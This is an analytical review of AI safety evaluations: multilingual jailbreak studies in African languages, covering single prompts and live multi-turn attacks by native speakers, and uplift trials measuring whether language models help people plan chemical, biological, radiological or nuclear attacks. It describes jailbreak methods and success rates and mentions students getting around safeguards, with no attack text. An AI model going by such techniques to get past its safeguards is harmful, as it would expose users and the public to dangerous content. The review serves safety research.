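Marx and Dunaiski contrast this with the 83% that Deng and colleagues reported for Swahili in 2023. The comparison makes the older model look worse than it should, because the 83% came from prompts with an extra instruction meant to defeat the safeguards. With translation alone the figure was 7.9%, so single messages in Swahili may never have been very effective at getting past the safeguards. The fall in isiZulu, from 53% for GPT-4 to at most 17.4%, is better evidence of progress, although the prompts and models differed.

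Broader evidence suggests that the gap between languages has narrowed. In *ROK-FORTRESS*, Lee, Maurya and colleagues (2026) reran Deng and colleagues' prompts on 13 later models. Overall, 24.5% of replies in low-resource languages were unsafe, compared with 22.2% in high-resource ones, a difference that could easily be due to chance (p = 0.24). Some models still had large gaps, including Llama 3.1 8B (17.4 points) and Mistral Large 3 (8.8 points).

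Single messages can still draw harmful replies in some languages. In *Red-Teaming Large Language Models in Low-Resource African Languages*, Anyanwu, Lemofouet and colleagues (2026) tested six models in Yoruba and Nigerian Pidgin, with two native speakers of each language scoring the replies. GPT-4o mini gave harmful replies to 18% of the prompts in English and 41% in Yoruba. With about 120 replies scored per model and language, the 95% interval for that difference runs from roughly 12 to 34 points. Marx and Dunaiski had found rates below 10% for the same model in all four of their languages. The prompts may explain some of the difference between the studies, since Anyanwu and colleagues wrote more than half of theirs about Nigerian situations.

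Native speakers also noticed when a model gave few harmful replies only because it didn't understand the prompts. Qwen3 32B gave harmful replies to 1% of the Yoruba prompts, but it understood just 8% of them. Gemini 2.0 Flash understood 92% and gave harmful replies to 6%, which is much better evidence of safety. The comprehension scores aren't entirely reliable, though. Annotators scored GPT-4o mini as understanding only half of the English prompts, which is hard to believe unless they counted many of its refusals as misunderstandings.

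### Longer conversations

Marx and Dunaiski then tested 55 longer conversations, chosen from a dataset in which people had already jailbroken a model in English. Software sent the people's messages in their original order, either in English or in machine translation. The rate of harmful replies in English ranged from 52.7% for Claude 3.5 Haiku to 83.6% for GPT-4o mini. In both isiXhosa and isiZulu, it ranged from 21.8% to 58.2%. Because all 55 conversations had already jailbroken a model, the rates do not estimate how often an ordinary attacker would succeed.

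For the live test, they recruited three native speakers each of Afrikaans, isiXhosa and isiZulu, one of Swahili, and three people to test in English. The only other detail they give about the native speakers is that they were also fluent in English. Swahili is mainly an East African language, which may be why a South African university found just one speaker. Each tester corrected the machine translation of an opening message, then continued the conversation towards the same goal, for up to ten messages in all.

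| Language | Testers | Fixed script | Live testers | Gain (points) | Range between testers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 3 | 72.7% | 88.1% | 15.3 | 79–94% |
| Afrikaans | 3 | 69.4% | 89.4% | 20.0 | 87–91% |
| Swahili | 1 | 62.3% | 63.3% | 1.0 | – |
| isiZulu | 3 | 49.1% | 61.7% | 12.7 | 29–79% |
| isiXhosa | 3 | 45.7% | 58.0% | 12.3 | 37–74% |

Marx and Dunaiski report an overall rise from 59.8% to 75.8%, but only the first figure weights the five languages equally. With equal weights, the live testers' average is 72.1%, and the rise is 12.3 points rather than 16.

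### Whether better translation explains the gain

Marx and Dunaiski conclude that translation quality is the critical factor in whether a jailbreak works in a low-resource language. By their account, the fixed scripts failed in isiXhosa and isiZulu because machine translation had garbled them, and native speakers corrected the errors.

The English result weakens this explanation, because live testers beat the English script by 15.3 points even though nobody had to translate it. If people add about 15 points in any language by adapting to the model's replies, better translation isn't needed to explain the smaller gains in isiZulu and isiXhosa. Only Afrikaans gained more than English, by 4.7 points, but it had the best machine translations of the four languages and so had the least to gain from correction.

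Marx and Dunaiski also point to a correlation of up to 0.92 between translation quality and the success of the fixed scripts. A correlation that strong was probably calculated from each language's average. With four languages, it would have a p-value of about 0.08, and other differences between the languages could produce it. For example, models probably work better in Afrikaans than in isiXhosa, because Afrikaans is closely related to Dutch and has more text online. Models did produce more gibberish in isiXhosa and isiZulu, which could be due to bad translation but also to the models' poor ability in those languages.

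Deng and colleagues had tested translation quality more directly. When they replaced native speakers' translations with machine translations, ChatGPT's rate of unsafe replies rose from 10.2% to 11.2%. This small increase suggests that translation quality isn't critical, though they used single messages, and errors may matter more when they build up over a conversation.

Better translation probably helped somewhat. In isiXhosa, it could have added several points while adaptation added fewer than it did in English, perhaps because a model that keeps failing to follow the conversation is harder to steer. To separate the two effects, researchers could ask native speakers to correct the whole script and then have software send it unchanged. Any improvement over the machine-translated script would come from better translation, and any further improvement by live testers would come from adaptation.

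### Different models and different judges

The comparison is also uneven because the fixed-script averages cover all seven models, but the live testers attacked only GPT-4o, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Grok 3 mini. They did not attack Claude 3.5 Haiku, the most resistant model overall. Leaving Claude out raises the fixed-script average for isiXhosa from 45.7% to 49.7%, which removes a third of the gain. The testers also did not attack GPT-4o mini, one of the easiest models to jailbreak, so the mismatch does not always favour them.

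The live testers also decided for themselves when they had succeeded, whereas an annotator classified the scripted conversations. Chouldechova and colleagues give a formula for what this can do. Let $\alpha$ be the true success rate, $t$ the share of real successes that a judge recognises, and $f$ the share of failures that the judge wrongly counts as successes. Then, on average,

$$\text{measured rate} = t\alpha + f(1-\alpha)$$

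Suppose 60% of conversations really succeed in both tests, and both kinds of judge recognise 95% of the successes. If the annotator wrongly counts 5% of failures as successes and the testers wrongly count 25%, the measured rates will be 59% and 67%, an 8-point gain with no difference in skill or translation. Testers who can stop once they record a success have some reason to judge generously, which could have inflated the results in every language, including English.

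### Three speakers of isiZulu

The average success rate for isiZulu is not close to that of any of the three people who tested it. One succeeded in 29% of conversations, another in 79%, and the third, judging from the average, in about 77%. A machine-translated script succeeded in 49%. A developer who hired only the first speaker would have concluded that a native speaker does much worse than the script, while hiring only one of the others would have suggested a gain of nearly 30 points.

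Chance is unlikely to explain the gap between testers. The percentages fit 7 successes in 24 conversations for the weakest tester and 26 in 33 for the strongest. If the conversations were independent, the 95% interval for the difference would be about 27 to 73 percentage points. Some of the difference may come from the tasks, since the testers may not have worked on the same conversations. Marx and Dunaiski attribute the variation partly to people's skill and conversational strategies.

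Their paper illustrates how much one person can change a result. Its conclusion reports gains of 28.6% for isiXhosa and 30.6% for isiZulu, more than twice the gains in its main table. Those figures are close to the gains over the script achieved by the single best speaker of each language, 28.4 and 29.7 points.

Three speakers aren't enough either. The standard deviation between the isiZulu speakers was about 28 points, so the standard error of their average is 28/√3, or about 16 points, more than the 12.7-point gain. Marx and Dunaiski report that live testing was significantly better overall (p < 0.001), but they compared conversations as if each came from a different person. Afrikaans is an exception because its three speakers were within 5 points of one another, so their 20-point gain is unlikely to depend on who signed up.

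If 28 points is typical, estimating the average success rate of isiZulu speakers to within 10 points would take about 30 of them. That number is uncertain because it rests on three people, but few rosters come close to it. If each of the roughly 100 people who tested GPT-4o for OpenAI had covered one of the roster's 45 languages, there would have been an average of just over two per language. Anyanwu and colleagues had two annotators per language and say that qualified ones were scarce.

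Averages can also mislead in comparisons between people and software. *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025) notes that open competitions attract many inexperienced attackers, whose failures lower the human average. The weakest isiZulu speaker similarly lowered the average for a group of three. That person's results belong in an estimate of what ordinary speakers experience, but the two stronger speakers' results are more informative about whether people can find failures that software misses.

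### More people or more attempts

A developer who can pay for ten attempts in a language could give them all to one speaker or give one each to ten speakers. Suppose that half of all speakers trigger a certain failure with probability 0.4 on each attempt, and the other half never do. Both plans trigger the failure twice on average, but the chance of triggering it at least once is about 50% with one speaker and 89% with ten.

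If one randomly chosen speaker makes all ten attempts, there is an even chance that none of the attempts can find the failure, so the chance of finding it is 0.5 × (1 − 0.6¹⁰), or 0.50. If ten speakers make one attempt each, every attempt has a 0.2 probability of finding the failure, and the chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.8¹⁰, or 0.89.

More generally, let $m$ speakers make $k$ attempts each, and let $p$ be a speaker's chance of success per attempt, which varies from person to person. If the attempts are independent once $p$ is fixed, the discovery probability is

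$$1 - \left(\mathbb{E}\left[(1-p)^k\right]\right)^m$$

The expectation is the chance that a randomly chosen speaker fails on every attempt. For a fixed total of $mk$ attempts, adding people raises the discovery probability unless all speakers are equally able, in which case it stays the same. In the example, two speakers with five attempts each would find the failure with probability 0.71, and five speakers with two attempts each would find it with probability 0.85. Most of the benefit therefore comes from the first few extra people.

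Real testers learn from their early attempts, so a tenth try may be better than a first, and each new person takes time to find and train. But a speaker who has run out of ideas will tend to repeat old ones, and the formula then overstates the value of extra attempts by the same person.

The example illustrates failures that some speakers cannot trigger at all. The failures that Marx and Dunaiski measured were much easier to find. Even the least successful isiZulu speaker, who triggered a failure in 29% of conversations, would have had a 97% chance of triggering at least one in ten conversations. Testing with one speaker was therefore enough to show that these models could fail in isiZulu, but not to show how often.

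All the testers were also pursuing goals that other people had set in English. The governments' joint test had the same limit. Anyanwu and colleagues' Nigerian prompts suggest that local harms deserve testing too. In Pidgin, their prompts about stereotypes and discrimination most often got a harmful reply, at 44%.

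## Amazon's weapons-planning study and who was eligible

A developer can't hire people who are planning a mass-casualty attack, so Amazon used stand-ins and published its eligibility rules. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues, July 2026) describes the study, in which more than 500 people wrote plans for chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear attacks. Some had help from an unreleased model, and others had only a search engine. Amazon ran the study with an outside evaluator, Nemesys Insights, to measure the model's uplift.

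Amazon's safety framework determined the study's target population. Under the framework, a model crosses the danger threshold if its instruction would enable someone who is not a subject-matter expert to reliably produce and deploy such a weapon. The researchers therefore had to decide who counted as a non-expert.

### A floor and a ceiling

Participants in the chemical exercise had to have completed at least one college-level course in chemistry or a related subject. They could be partway through a chemistry degree but could not have finished one, and a similar limit applied to experience from work or hobbies. The biological and radiological exercises had similar rules. For biology, a course in anatomy, nutrition or ecology did not count.

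The nuclear exercise required no training in nuclear science and allowed participants to have taken at most two courses in it. The scenario was about smuggling, which no standard course teaches, so Gupta and colleagues saw little difference between people with slight training and people with none.

These rules are far more exact than a call for "demonstrated expertise", and another team could use them to recruit comparable people. They also let readers ask who was eligible but had no chance of taking part.

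### From 7,000 invitations to 527 participants

The organizers invited over 7,000 people, of whom more than 2,000 registered. The study ended with 527 usable participants, about one in 13 of those invited. (The group sizes in the paper's table add up to 531, an unexplained but trivial difference.)

The sampling frame consisted of student and faculty mailing lists, people reached through social media, and the organizers' professional contacts, including professors. It undercovered people like a warehouse worker who took one chemistry course 15 years ago. Such a person was eligible but could have heard about the study only through social media, if at all.

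The roughly 5,000 people who were invited but did not register are nonrespondents, though many may have been ineligible anyway. Another 1,500 registered but do not appear in the results, some because they failed the vetting. A faculty mailing list includes many people with degrees, which is overcoverage, and removing them does no harm. Other registrants may have dropped out or written unusable plans, and losing them could bias the results. Gupta and colleagues do not say how many people they lost for each reason.

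An earlier Amazon report suggests that the second kind of loss could be large. *Evaluating Nova 2.0 Lite model under Amazon's Frontier Model Safety Framework* (Krishna, Memelli and colleagues, 2026) describes an uplift study by Nemesys with "nearly 800 participants", which also found meaningful uplift only in the radiological domain. It was probably the same study. If so, and if the 800 were all plan-writers, about a third of them are missing from the analysis. People who give up on a hard task would probably have written some of the worst plans. If more participants gave up without the model than with it, the remaining plans would make the model look less helpful than it was.

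Registrants also gave their age, citizenship and any military affiliation, but the paper does not include these details. Readers can therefore compare the participants with the eligibility rules, but not with everyone who was eligible.

Uplift studies normally recruit this way. Paskov, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *RCTs for Frontier AI Governance*, interviewed 16 people who had run such studies and found that most recruited whoever was convenient, through partner organizations, social media or targeted outreach. The median study had 110 participants, so Amazon's was unusually large.

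### Three groups and a rule

In each domain, the organizers divided participants into three groups of 35 to 49 people. On the first day, two groups planned for six hours with a search engine, while the third used the model under a false name that hid its developer. One of the search-engine groups returned on a second day and spent four hours revising its plans with the model.

The study measured uplift in two ways. For new plans, the researchers compared the group that started with the model against both search-engine groups. For revised plans, they compared the returning group's second-day scores with its first-day scores. No group came back to revise without the model, so any improvement in the revised plans could come partly from the four extra hours of work.

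Specialists graded each plan four to six times without knowing whether its writer had used the model. Facilitators had removed phrases that would have revealed this. Technical experts scored qualities such as accuracy and completeness, and experts on terrorism or organised crime judged whether the attacker would succeed or be caught.

The core test for "material uplift" required at least one measure to show an improvement that was both statistically significant, after correction for testing many measures, and at least a tenth of the measure's range, such as 10 points on a scale from 0 to 100%. That measure had to meet both conditions for new plans and for revised ones.

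This test is hard to pass with groups of this size. Suppose scores on a 100-point measure have a standard deviation of 20 points and the correction covers 20 measures. With 45 people using the model and 92 not using it, the standard error of the difference is 20 × √(1/45 + 1/92), or 3.6 points, so a difference has to exceed about 11 points to be significant. A true uplift of 10 points, large enough to count as material, would be significant on that measure less than half the time. The test also requires a second comparison to pass, which lowers the chance further. A domain could therefore fail the test despite moderate uplift.

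### Uplift in one domain

| Domain | Minimum training | People | Model's instruction rated expert-level | Material uplift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chemical | one course | 137 | 69% | no |
| Biological | one course | 139 | 19% | no |
| Radiological | one course covering radiation | 120 | 68% | yes |
| Nuclear | none | 135 | 26% | no |

Only the radiological domain met the rule, and that result is a little unclear because the rule requires improvement in both new and revised plans, while Gupta and colleagues describe significant radiological improvement only in new ones. In the chemical domain, the model improved the operational side of revised plans by an amount close to the threshold, but did not improve the science.

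In response, Amazon trained the model on examples aimed at the radiological problem and updated its content filter. The changed model no longer exceeded the thresholds when Amazon retested it with the same framework. The paper does not give the number of people in the retest, which matters because a smaller test would be more likely to find nothing.

Gupta and colleagues conclude that uplift depends on the domain, but it could also depend on who took part. Fewer students choose a course that covers radiation than introductory chemistry, so the radiological participants may have been keener or more advanced science students than the rest. The study cannot separate these explanations because the domains differed in both their tasks and their minimum entry requirements.

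The chemical result is also puzzling. Graders rated the model's instruction as expert-level in 69% of cases, yet the plans did not become materially better. Perhaps a search engine was already good enough, or the test missed a real improvement. People with one or two chemistry courses may also have been unable to make full use of expert instruction. If so, people with more training, whom the eligibility limit excluded, might have gained more.

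### Leaving out people with no training

Gupta and colleagues justify the floor by arguing that people with no scientific training could not act on a model's instructions, and that they would face so many other obstacles that even a very capable model would add little risk. Both reasons are plausible, but they are predictions about how much a model helps such people, which is what an uplift study is meant to measure. The first will also become less reliable as models get better at explaining things to beginners.

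A small effect per person can matter if the excluded group is large. Untrained people might outnumber those between the floor and the ceiling by ten to one, with each person equally likely to attempt an attack. The model would then add the same total risk through both groups if it raised an untrained person's chance of success by a tenth as much.

Mixing untrained people into the main groups would still be a mistake, because it would dilute any effect among people with some training. A developer could instead test a few dozen untrained people as a separate group. The nuclear exercise already accepted people who had taken no relevant courses, so the format can evidently accommodate them.

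### Leaving out people with degrees

Including people with more expertise does not inflate the measured uplift when participants are randomly assigned to groups. The first argument for the ceiling is that it would, because these people could already plan an attack and their existing skill would be confused with the model's help. But an expert who would score 80 with or without the model raises the average of whichever group they join, and random assignment puts experts in both groups in about equal proportions. The measured uplift is then the average of the uplift for experts and the uplift for non-experts, weighted by their shares of the participants.

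Suppose that a fifth of participants are such experts, and that the model raises non-experts' scores from 20 to 35. The average score is 32 without the model and 44 with it, so the measured uplift is 12 points instead of 15. If two-fifths were experts, it would be 9 points, below Amazon's 10-point minimum. Including experts who gain nothing therefore makes the measured uplift smaller than the non-experts' actual gain. Experts would raise the average uplift only if the model helped them more than it helped non-experts, which would itself be worrying.

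The argument for the ceiling is stronger if the organizers did not assign people at random, because one group could then contain more experts than another. A table in the paper lists the study as a randomized trial, but the description of its methods mentions only an attempt to give each group a similar mix of experience with language models. If staff placed people by hand, the ceiling at least limited how much the groups could differ in scientific skill.

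The argument also holds for the reliability test, which Amazon required the model to pass in addition to the core test. Graders estimated how likely the model-assisted plans were to succeed, and Amazon compared the average estimate with the success rate of known past plots. The test doesn't include plans written without the model, so experts' own skill would raise the result. Subtracting the estimates for those plans would be a simpler remedy than excluding experts.

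Gupta and colleagues' second argument is stronger. Under their safety policies, most developers assess whether a model enables people who could not otherwise pose a credible threat, and an expert's results do not show whether it does. *Frontier AI Biosafety Thresholds* (2025), from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, describes a convergence on uplift to non-experts as the critical threshold for biology, although some companies' frameworks also include other thresholds.

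The argument has limits, because other developers also set thresholds for more skilled users. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) has one threshold for helping novices with a basic technical background create known biological or chemical threats, and a higher one that includes enabling an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) also has two levels, and the higher one concerns well-resourced teams, for example with millions of dollars and recent PhDs, that could use a model in place of a world-leading specialist. Amazon's framework has a single threshold for these weapons, so its policy, like its study, leaves out what a model might do for experts.

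Amazon's limit on participants' qualifications does not match Anthropic's lower level either. That level covers people with basic technical backgrounds, and Anthropic gives undergraduate science and engineering degrees as an example. Someone who has just finished a chemistry degree is too qualified for Amazon's chemical exercise but falls within Anthropic's lower level. A developer that tested only Amazon's non-experts and PhD-level specialists would miss such graduates. Testing each level of training as a separate group would avoid this, and some biology trials have tested novices and experts separately.

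### Playing a lone attacker

Participants wrote their plans in the first person, as an assigned character. Each scenario came with a profile about a page long, based on real types of attacker, that described the character's life history, path to radicalization and motives. In three domains, the character was a lone "incel" (involuntary celibate) with $7,500. The organizers thought that this ideology fit nuclear weapons poorly, so the nuclear character was a black-market smuggler with apocalyptic beliefs and $75,000. The organizers also fixed the weapon, the target and the goal.

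Giving everyone the same character and budget made the plans easier to compare. But a student learns only what the attacker wants from a profile, and still has a student's knowledge and patience and no reason to fear arrest. Paskov and colleagues report that stand-ins differ systematically from real adversaries in their motivations, incentives and constraints, so the result depends on how well the task and rewards make up for these differences.

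Time is one such constraint. Participants had six hours for a new plan, whereas a real attacker might have weeks or months. The organizers asked graders to make allowances for brief notes. A model that mainly saves time would help a hurried student more than a patient attacker, but a patient attacker could ask many more questions and might get more out of the model. It is hard to say which effect is larger.

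The profiles also excluded some classes of threat actor, such as groups and institutions. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025) points out that uplift to these actors matters for some threats, but assumes that most studies will use college students, who are likely to be motivated and already familiar with AI systems. A group that includes a trained chemist may gain little from a model, while a well-funded group without one may gain more than Amazon's lone character, because money removes other obstacles and leaves lack of knowledge as the main one. A single student role-playing a character with $7,500 would not reveal these differences.

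Students could also differ from other people in their familiarity with AI. One of Paskov and colleagues' interviewees, who worked at an AI company, expected little uplift among people who had never used such tools, but thought the same people might succeed after six months of learning. Amazon's organizers tried to spread experience with language models evenly across the groups, which makes the comparison fairer but doesn't make the participants as experienced as the people a developer is worried about.

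Finally, each domain had only one scenario. Another interviewee warned that finding no uplift on one route to an attack does not rule it out on others. Recruiting more students would give a more precise estimate for the same scenario. Suppose a model's true uplift varies between scenarios with a standard deviation of 8 points, and the limited number of participants adds a standard error of 3.6 points. A one-scenario study would then estimate uplift across the whole domain with a standard error of √(8² + 3.6²), or about 8.8 points. Dividing the same participants among four randomly chosen scenarios would reduce this to about 5.4 points, whereas doubling the participants in the single scenario would reduce it only to about 8.4.

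## Biology trials with novices and experts

Amazon tested people with little or no scientific training. Other organizations have run biology trials with laboratory novices, students, PhD biologists and mixed teams, and their results range from no detectable uplift to a roughly fourfold improvement. Much of that variation comes from differences in the participants and their tasks.

### Average uplift across skill levels

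Take the target population to be everyone who might attempt a harmful task, and divide it by skill level. Let $s_g$ be the share of the population at level $g$, and $u_g$ the average uplift at that level, meaning the success rate with a model minus the success rate without it. The average uplift is then

$$U = \sum_g s_g u_g$$

A trial that recruits only novices estimates $u_{\text{novice}}$. If the rest of the population is trained, using that estimate for $U$ gives an error of $s_{\text{trained}} \times (u_{\text{novice}} - u_{\text{trained}})$. This is the coverage formula, with trained people as the group missing from the frame.

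Suppose 1,000 people would attempt some task, 950 of them novices and 50 with relevant training. Novices succeed 1% of the time with or without a model, while the model raises trained people's success rate from 20% to 40%. A perfectly run novice trial would find zero uplift. That is the right answer for a regulator who asks whether the model gives untrained people an ability they lacked, but not for one who asks whether more attempts will succeed. Across all 1,000 people, the expected number of successes rises from 19.5 to 29.5, an average uplift of 1 percentage point.

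A trial of only trained people would produce the opposite error. Its estimate of 20 points would be correct for them but 20 times too high for the whole population.

The formula works only if uplift is a difference in success rates. A model that raises novices' success rate from 1% to 4% quadruples it but adds only 3 percentage points. A model that raises trained people's rate from 40% to 60% multiplies it by only 1.5 but adds 20 points. Reporting uplift as a ratio can therefore make the smaller effect look like the larger one.

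### 153 novices in a laboratory

Earlier laboratory trials had ten participants or fewer. For *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) recruited 153 people from the Boston area through universities, social media, recruitment platforms and community events. The participants worked alone for eight weeks in the summer of 2025, in four-hour sessions, on five tasks that model how a scientist makes a virus from its genetic sequence. The researchers gave them goals but no instructions.

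A novice here was someone with at most two weeks of hands-on experience in the relevant laboratory techniques. Four-fifths were undergraduates, and half came from a biological field, so many already knew some biology.

The researchers randomly assigned 77 participants to use language models and the internet, and 76 to use the internet alone, with AI tools blocked. The models were the best then available from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, including Claude Opus 4, Gemini 2.5 and o3. They ran without the classifiers that normally screen for dangerous requests. Everyone first took a four-hour course in using such models.

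The preregistered main outcome was completing all three core tasks. Four participants with models (5.2%) and five without (6.6%) did so. The ratio of the two rates is 0.79, with a 95% interval from 0.24 to 2.62, so the data are compatible with models cutting completions by three-quarters or more than doubling them. The interval is wide because the tasks were much harder than expected. The researchers had planned for completion rates of 18.8% without models and 40.4% with them. At the rate they saw, the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds.

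Models seemed to help with parts of the work. In cell culture (keeping living cells growing), 68.8% of participants with models succeeded, compared with 55.3% of those without (p = 0.059), and the model users succeeded about six days sooner. They were also ahead at 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked. Pooling all five tasks, Hong and colleagues estimated that models raise success on a typical task by a factor of 1.42, with an interval from 0.74 to 2.62. Because completions were rare, they chose this analysis after the trial, which makes it weaker evidence than the registered outcome.

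Active Site, which ran the trial, concludes in *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?* that the main result gives some confidence that there was no large effect. That seems fair, as long as "large" means something like a tripling.

The researchers also checked whether uplift in cell culture depended on previous experience in biology, and found no evidence that it did (p = 0.27). But they had excluded anyone with more than two weeks of practice, so the result provides almost no evidence about trained people.

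### 57 novices at a computer

*LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) found a much larger effect. Its 57 novices reported little or no experience of complex biological experiments. They worked on eight sets of biology problems, some with language models and the internet and some with the internet alone. They had up to 13 hours for the longest problem. The models were of the same generation as in the laboratory trial and included o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro and, from partway through the study, Claude Opus 4.

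Zhang and colleagues' main result is that novices with models were 4.16 times as accurate as novices without them, with a 95% interval from 2.63 to 6.87. They describe the interval as one for an odds ratio, and the 4.16 is probably an odds ratio too. They report adjusted accuracy of about 5% without models and over 17% with them, a ratio of about 3.5. An odds ratio of 4.16 fits these figures better, since it would raise accuracy from 5% to about 18%. The uplift is about 12 or 13 percentage points, and novices with models still got most answers wrong.

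Ten people, who had studied subjects such as film, English and sociology, answered all 206 questions in six of the eight sets. They alternated between working with and without models, so each person's results could be compared across the two conditions. This design estimates uplift efficiently for those ten people, but it poorly estimates how much uplift varies among novices. The other 47 participants had technical backgrounds and could program, and most did a single coding task.

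Most people working on the written questions were also in-house staff, and some participants had experience in testing or prompting language models. The participants were novices in biology but not necessarily in using AI, so a randomly chosen adult might benefit less from the same models.

Novices with models outscored experts on three of the four sets with expert scores. On a test of troubleshooting in virology, novices with models scored 28%, experts 22%, and novices without models 5%. Novices had up to 90 minutes per question and experts had only 15 to 30, which makes the novices' lead less impressive. The experts also worked without models, so their scores provide a baseline but can't be used to estimate $u_{\text{trained}}$.

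The models often did better alone than when novices used them. On a set of practical research questions, the models alone scored 60.5%, while novices using them scored 42.2%. Part of the measured uplift therefore depends on how much novices trust the models, which could change with regular use even if the models stayed the same.

On one long virology problem, participants without models scored 58%, and those with models scored 53%. The researchers had given everyone the key scientific paper, so nobody had to search for it, and they suspect this removed the models' advantage. If so, uplift depends on both skill and what the comparison group can already find.

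### How both results can hold

The models were similar, so the explanation must lie mostly in the tasks and the people. To finish a laboratory task, a person must get the information right and then carry out the work. If $q$ is the chance of getting the information right and $e$ is the chance of then carrying out the work successfully, the completion rate is $qe$.

If models multiplied $q$ by 3.5 and did not change $e$, the completion rate would also rise 3.5-fold, from 6.6% to 23%. The interval from the laboratory trial excludes an increase that large, so the gain on written questions did not fully carry over to the laboratory.

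A likely reason is that the comparison group in the laboratory had eight weeks to look things up, try again and learn from failures. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model. If models raised $q$ only from 60% to 75%, and $e$ was 11%, completions would rise from 6.6% to 8.3%, a difference that a trial with 153 people has almost no chance of detecting.

*Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and colleagues, 2026) found that a lack of manual skill, which no chatbot can supply, only partly explains the novices' failures. The researchers, from the biosecurity group SecureBio and the research institute RAND, went through the participants' notebooks and conversations with models. On one core task, only 29 model users used a combination of materials and a method that could have worked in their last attempt. Hong and colleagues' earlier count had suggested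 that most people failed at the manual work, because 56 of the 77 model users were recorded as requesting the right materials and only 12 of them succeeded. But many of the 56 had also requested wrong materials.

The success rate at the manual stage was therefore up to 12 in 29, or 41%, rather than 12 in 56, or 21%. The higher figure may overstate the average novice's ability, since people who chose correctly were probably better at the rest of the work too. Still, the models' bad advice seems to have been a substantial obstacle, which better models can reduce.

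### OpenAI's experts and students

Two earlier trials tested people with more training. OpenAI's *Building an early warning system for LLM-aided biological threat creation* (2024) describes a trial with 50 biologists with PhDs and professional laboratory experience, and 50 students who had taken at least one university biology course. Half of each group could use GPT-4 and the internet, and half could use only the internet. They answered questions about five stages of creating a biological threat, and specialists scored the answers out of 10 without knowing who had used the model.

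| Group | Gain in accuracy | Gain in completeness |
|---|---|---|
| 50 experts | 0.88 | 0.82 |
| 50 students | 0.25 | 0.41 |

None of the gains was statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons. Taken at face value, they give an average accuracy uplift of 0.57 for the trial's equal mix of experts and students, but 0.28 for a population with 19 students for every expert.

Experts used a special version of GPT-4 that answered dangerous questions directly, while students used the standard version. A simple text search found refusals in about 10% of the students' conversations and 1% of the experts'. OpenAI also noticed students spending time on getting around the safeguards. The experts' larger gain could therefore come from their training, their model, or both. The students, whose median age was 25, were also more educated and experienced than OpenAI had intended. OpenAI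 declined to draw strong conclusions from comparing the two groups.

The observed difference of 0.63 between the uplift for experts and the uplift for students could also be due to chance. If people's scores had a standard deviation of 1.5 points, then with 25 people in each of the four subgroups, each uplift would have a standard error of 0.42. The difference between the two uplifts would have a standard error of 0.6, almost as large as the difference itself. Estimating the difference in uplift between two equal groups takes four times as many people as estimating their average uplift with the same precision, which may be one reason such comparisons are rare.

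### RAND's teams

RAND tested teams instead of individuals. Mouton, Lucas and Guest (2024), in *The Operational Risks of AI in Large-Scale Biological Attacks*, formed 12 teams of three researchers. They suggested that each include a strategist, someone experienced in biology and someone experienced with language models. Over seven weeks, each team planned an attack for one of four fictional groups. Four teams had only the internet, and eight also had one of two language models from summer 2023.

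Experts in biology and security scored the plans on a nine-point scale. The average score was 3.52 without a model and 3.30 with one (p = 0.64). Judging from the reported test statistic, the 95% interval for the effect of a model runs from about 1.2 points worse to 0.8 points better. RAND concluded that language models do not increase the risk of such an attack. Walsh (2024) objected that this conclusion may overstate a result that concerned only planning.

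RAND also added three less balanced teams to one of the scenarios:

| Team | Internet only | With model A | With model B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mixed | 3.57 | 2.37 | 3.24 |
| Operational experience, little biology or AI | – | 2.12 | 1.25 |
| Language-model experience only | – | – | 5.24 |

Mouton and colleagues concluded that a team's composition seemed to matter more than its access to a model. The scores do vary far more between teams than between conditions. But none of the added teams worked without a model, so nobody can calculate their uplift. The operational teams might have scored even lower without a model.

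A team with no biological or operational background received the highest score of all 15 teams, 5.24. The score is probably somewhat generous, because only four experts rated the team's plan, and it did not go through the group discussion that lowered the other plans' scores by more than half a point on average. Still, the team seems to have done well on the biology by reading published papers carefully, not by using its skill with models. A label such as "no biology experience" may predict little about how three particular people will perform when each has 80 hours to learn.

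### Many novices or a few trained people

One reason to test novices is their number, which was also a reason to test the untrained people whom Amazon left out. If there were 1,000 untrained people for every trained one, an uplift of 0.02 percentage points among the untrained would produce as many additional successes as an uplift of 20 points among the trained. Novices are also the people whom a model could turn into a new threat.

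No trial could measure an effect that small, because an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 0.10% to 0.12% would require about 430,000 people in each group. A null result in a trial of 153 people therefore can't refute the argument from numbers. The results on written questions can't establish it either, because they concern answers and not completed work. The shares in the formula also refer to people who would attempt the task, and nobody knows how many of them are novices. If a lack of skill deters most novices from trying, the ratio could be far below 1,000 to 1.

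Novice trials already affect decisions, despite these limits. According to Zhang and colleagues, notable uplift in Anthropic's novice trials contributed to its decision to place Claude Opus 4 under stricter safeguards.

The case for testing trained people is that they are closer to success. In a task with five steps that must all work, a novice who gets each step right half the time finishes 3% of the time, and a trained person who gets each right 80% of the time finishes 33%. If a model adds 5 percentage points to every step for both, the novice's completion rate rises by about 2 points, to 5%, and the trained person's by 12 points, to 44%. The novice's gain is larger as a ratio (1.6, compared with 1.35), but the trained person's is six times as large in percentage points.

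Equal gains per step are an assumption, and a trained person may gain less or more. An expert who already knows the answers has less to learn. But Hong and colleagues suggest that experts can ask a model sharper questions and recognise its mistakes, whereas novices may not know when an answer is wrong or what to ask next. The notebooks support part of this, since many novices acted on bad advice. Similarly, Ben Ouagrham-Gormley draws on the history of weapons programmes in *Rethinking the De-skilling Narrative in AI and Biological Weapons Policy* to argue that people without a grounding in the field cannot judge what a model tells them, while experts can judge it better but still have to test it in the laboratory.

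Her history also shows that even trained people can struggle to succeed. When the Soviet Union moved production of an anthrax weapon to a facility in Kazakhstan, the staff had detailed protocols and samples but still needed five years and a visit from the weapon's designers. This weakens the case for expecting large uplift among experts, at least from written guidance alone.

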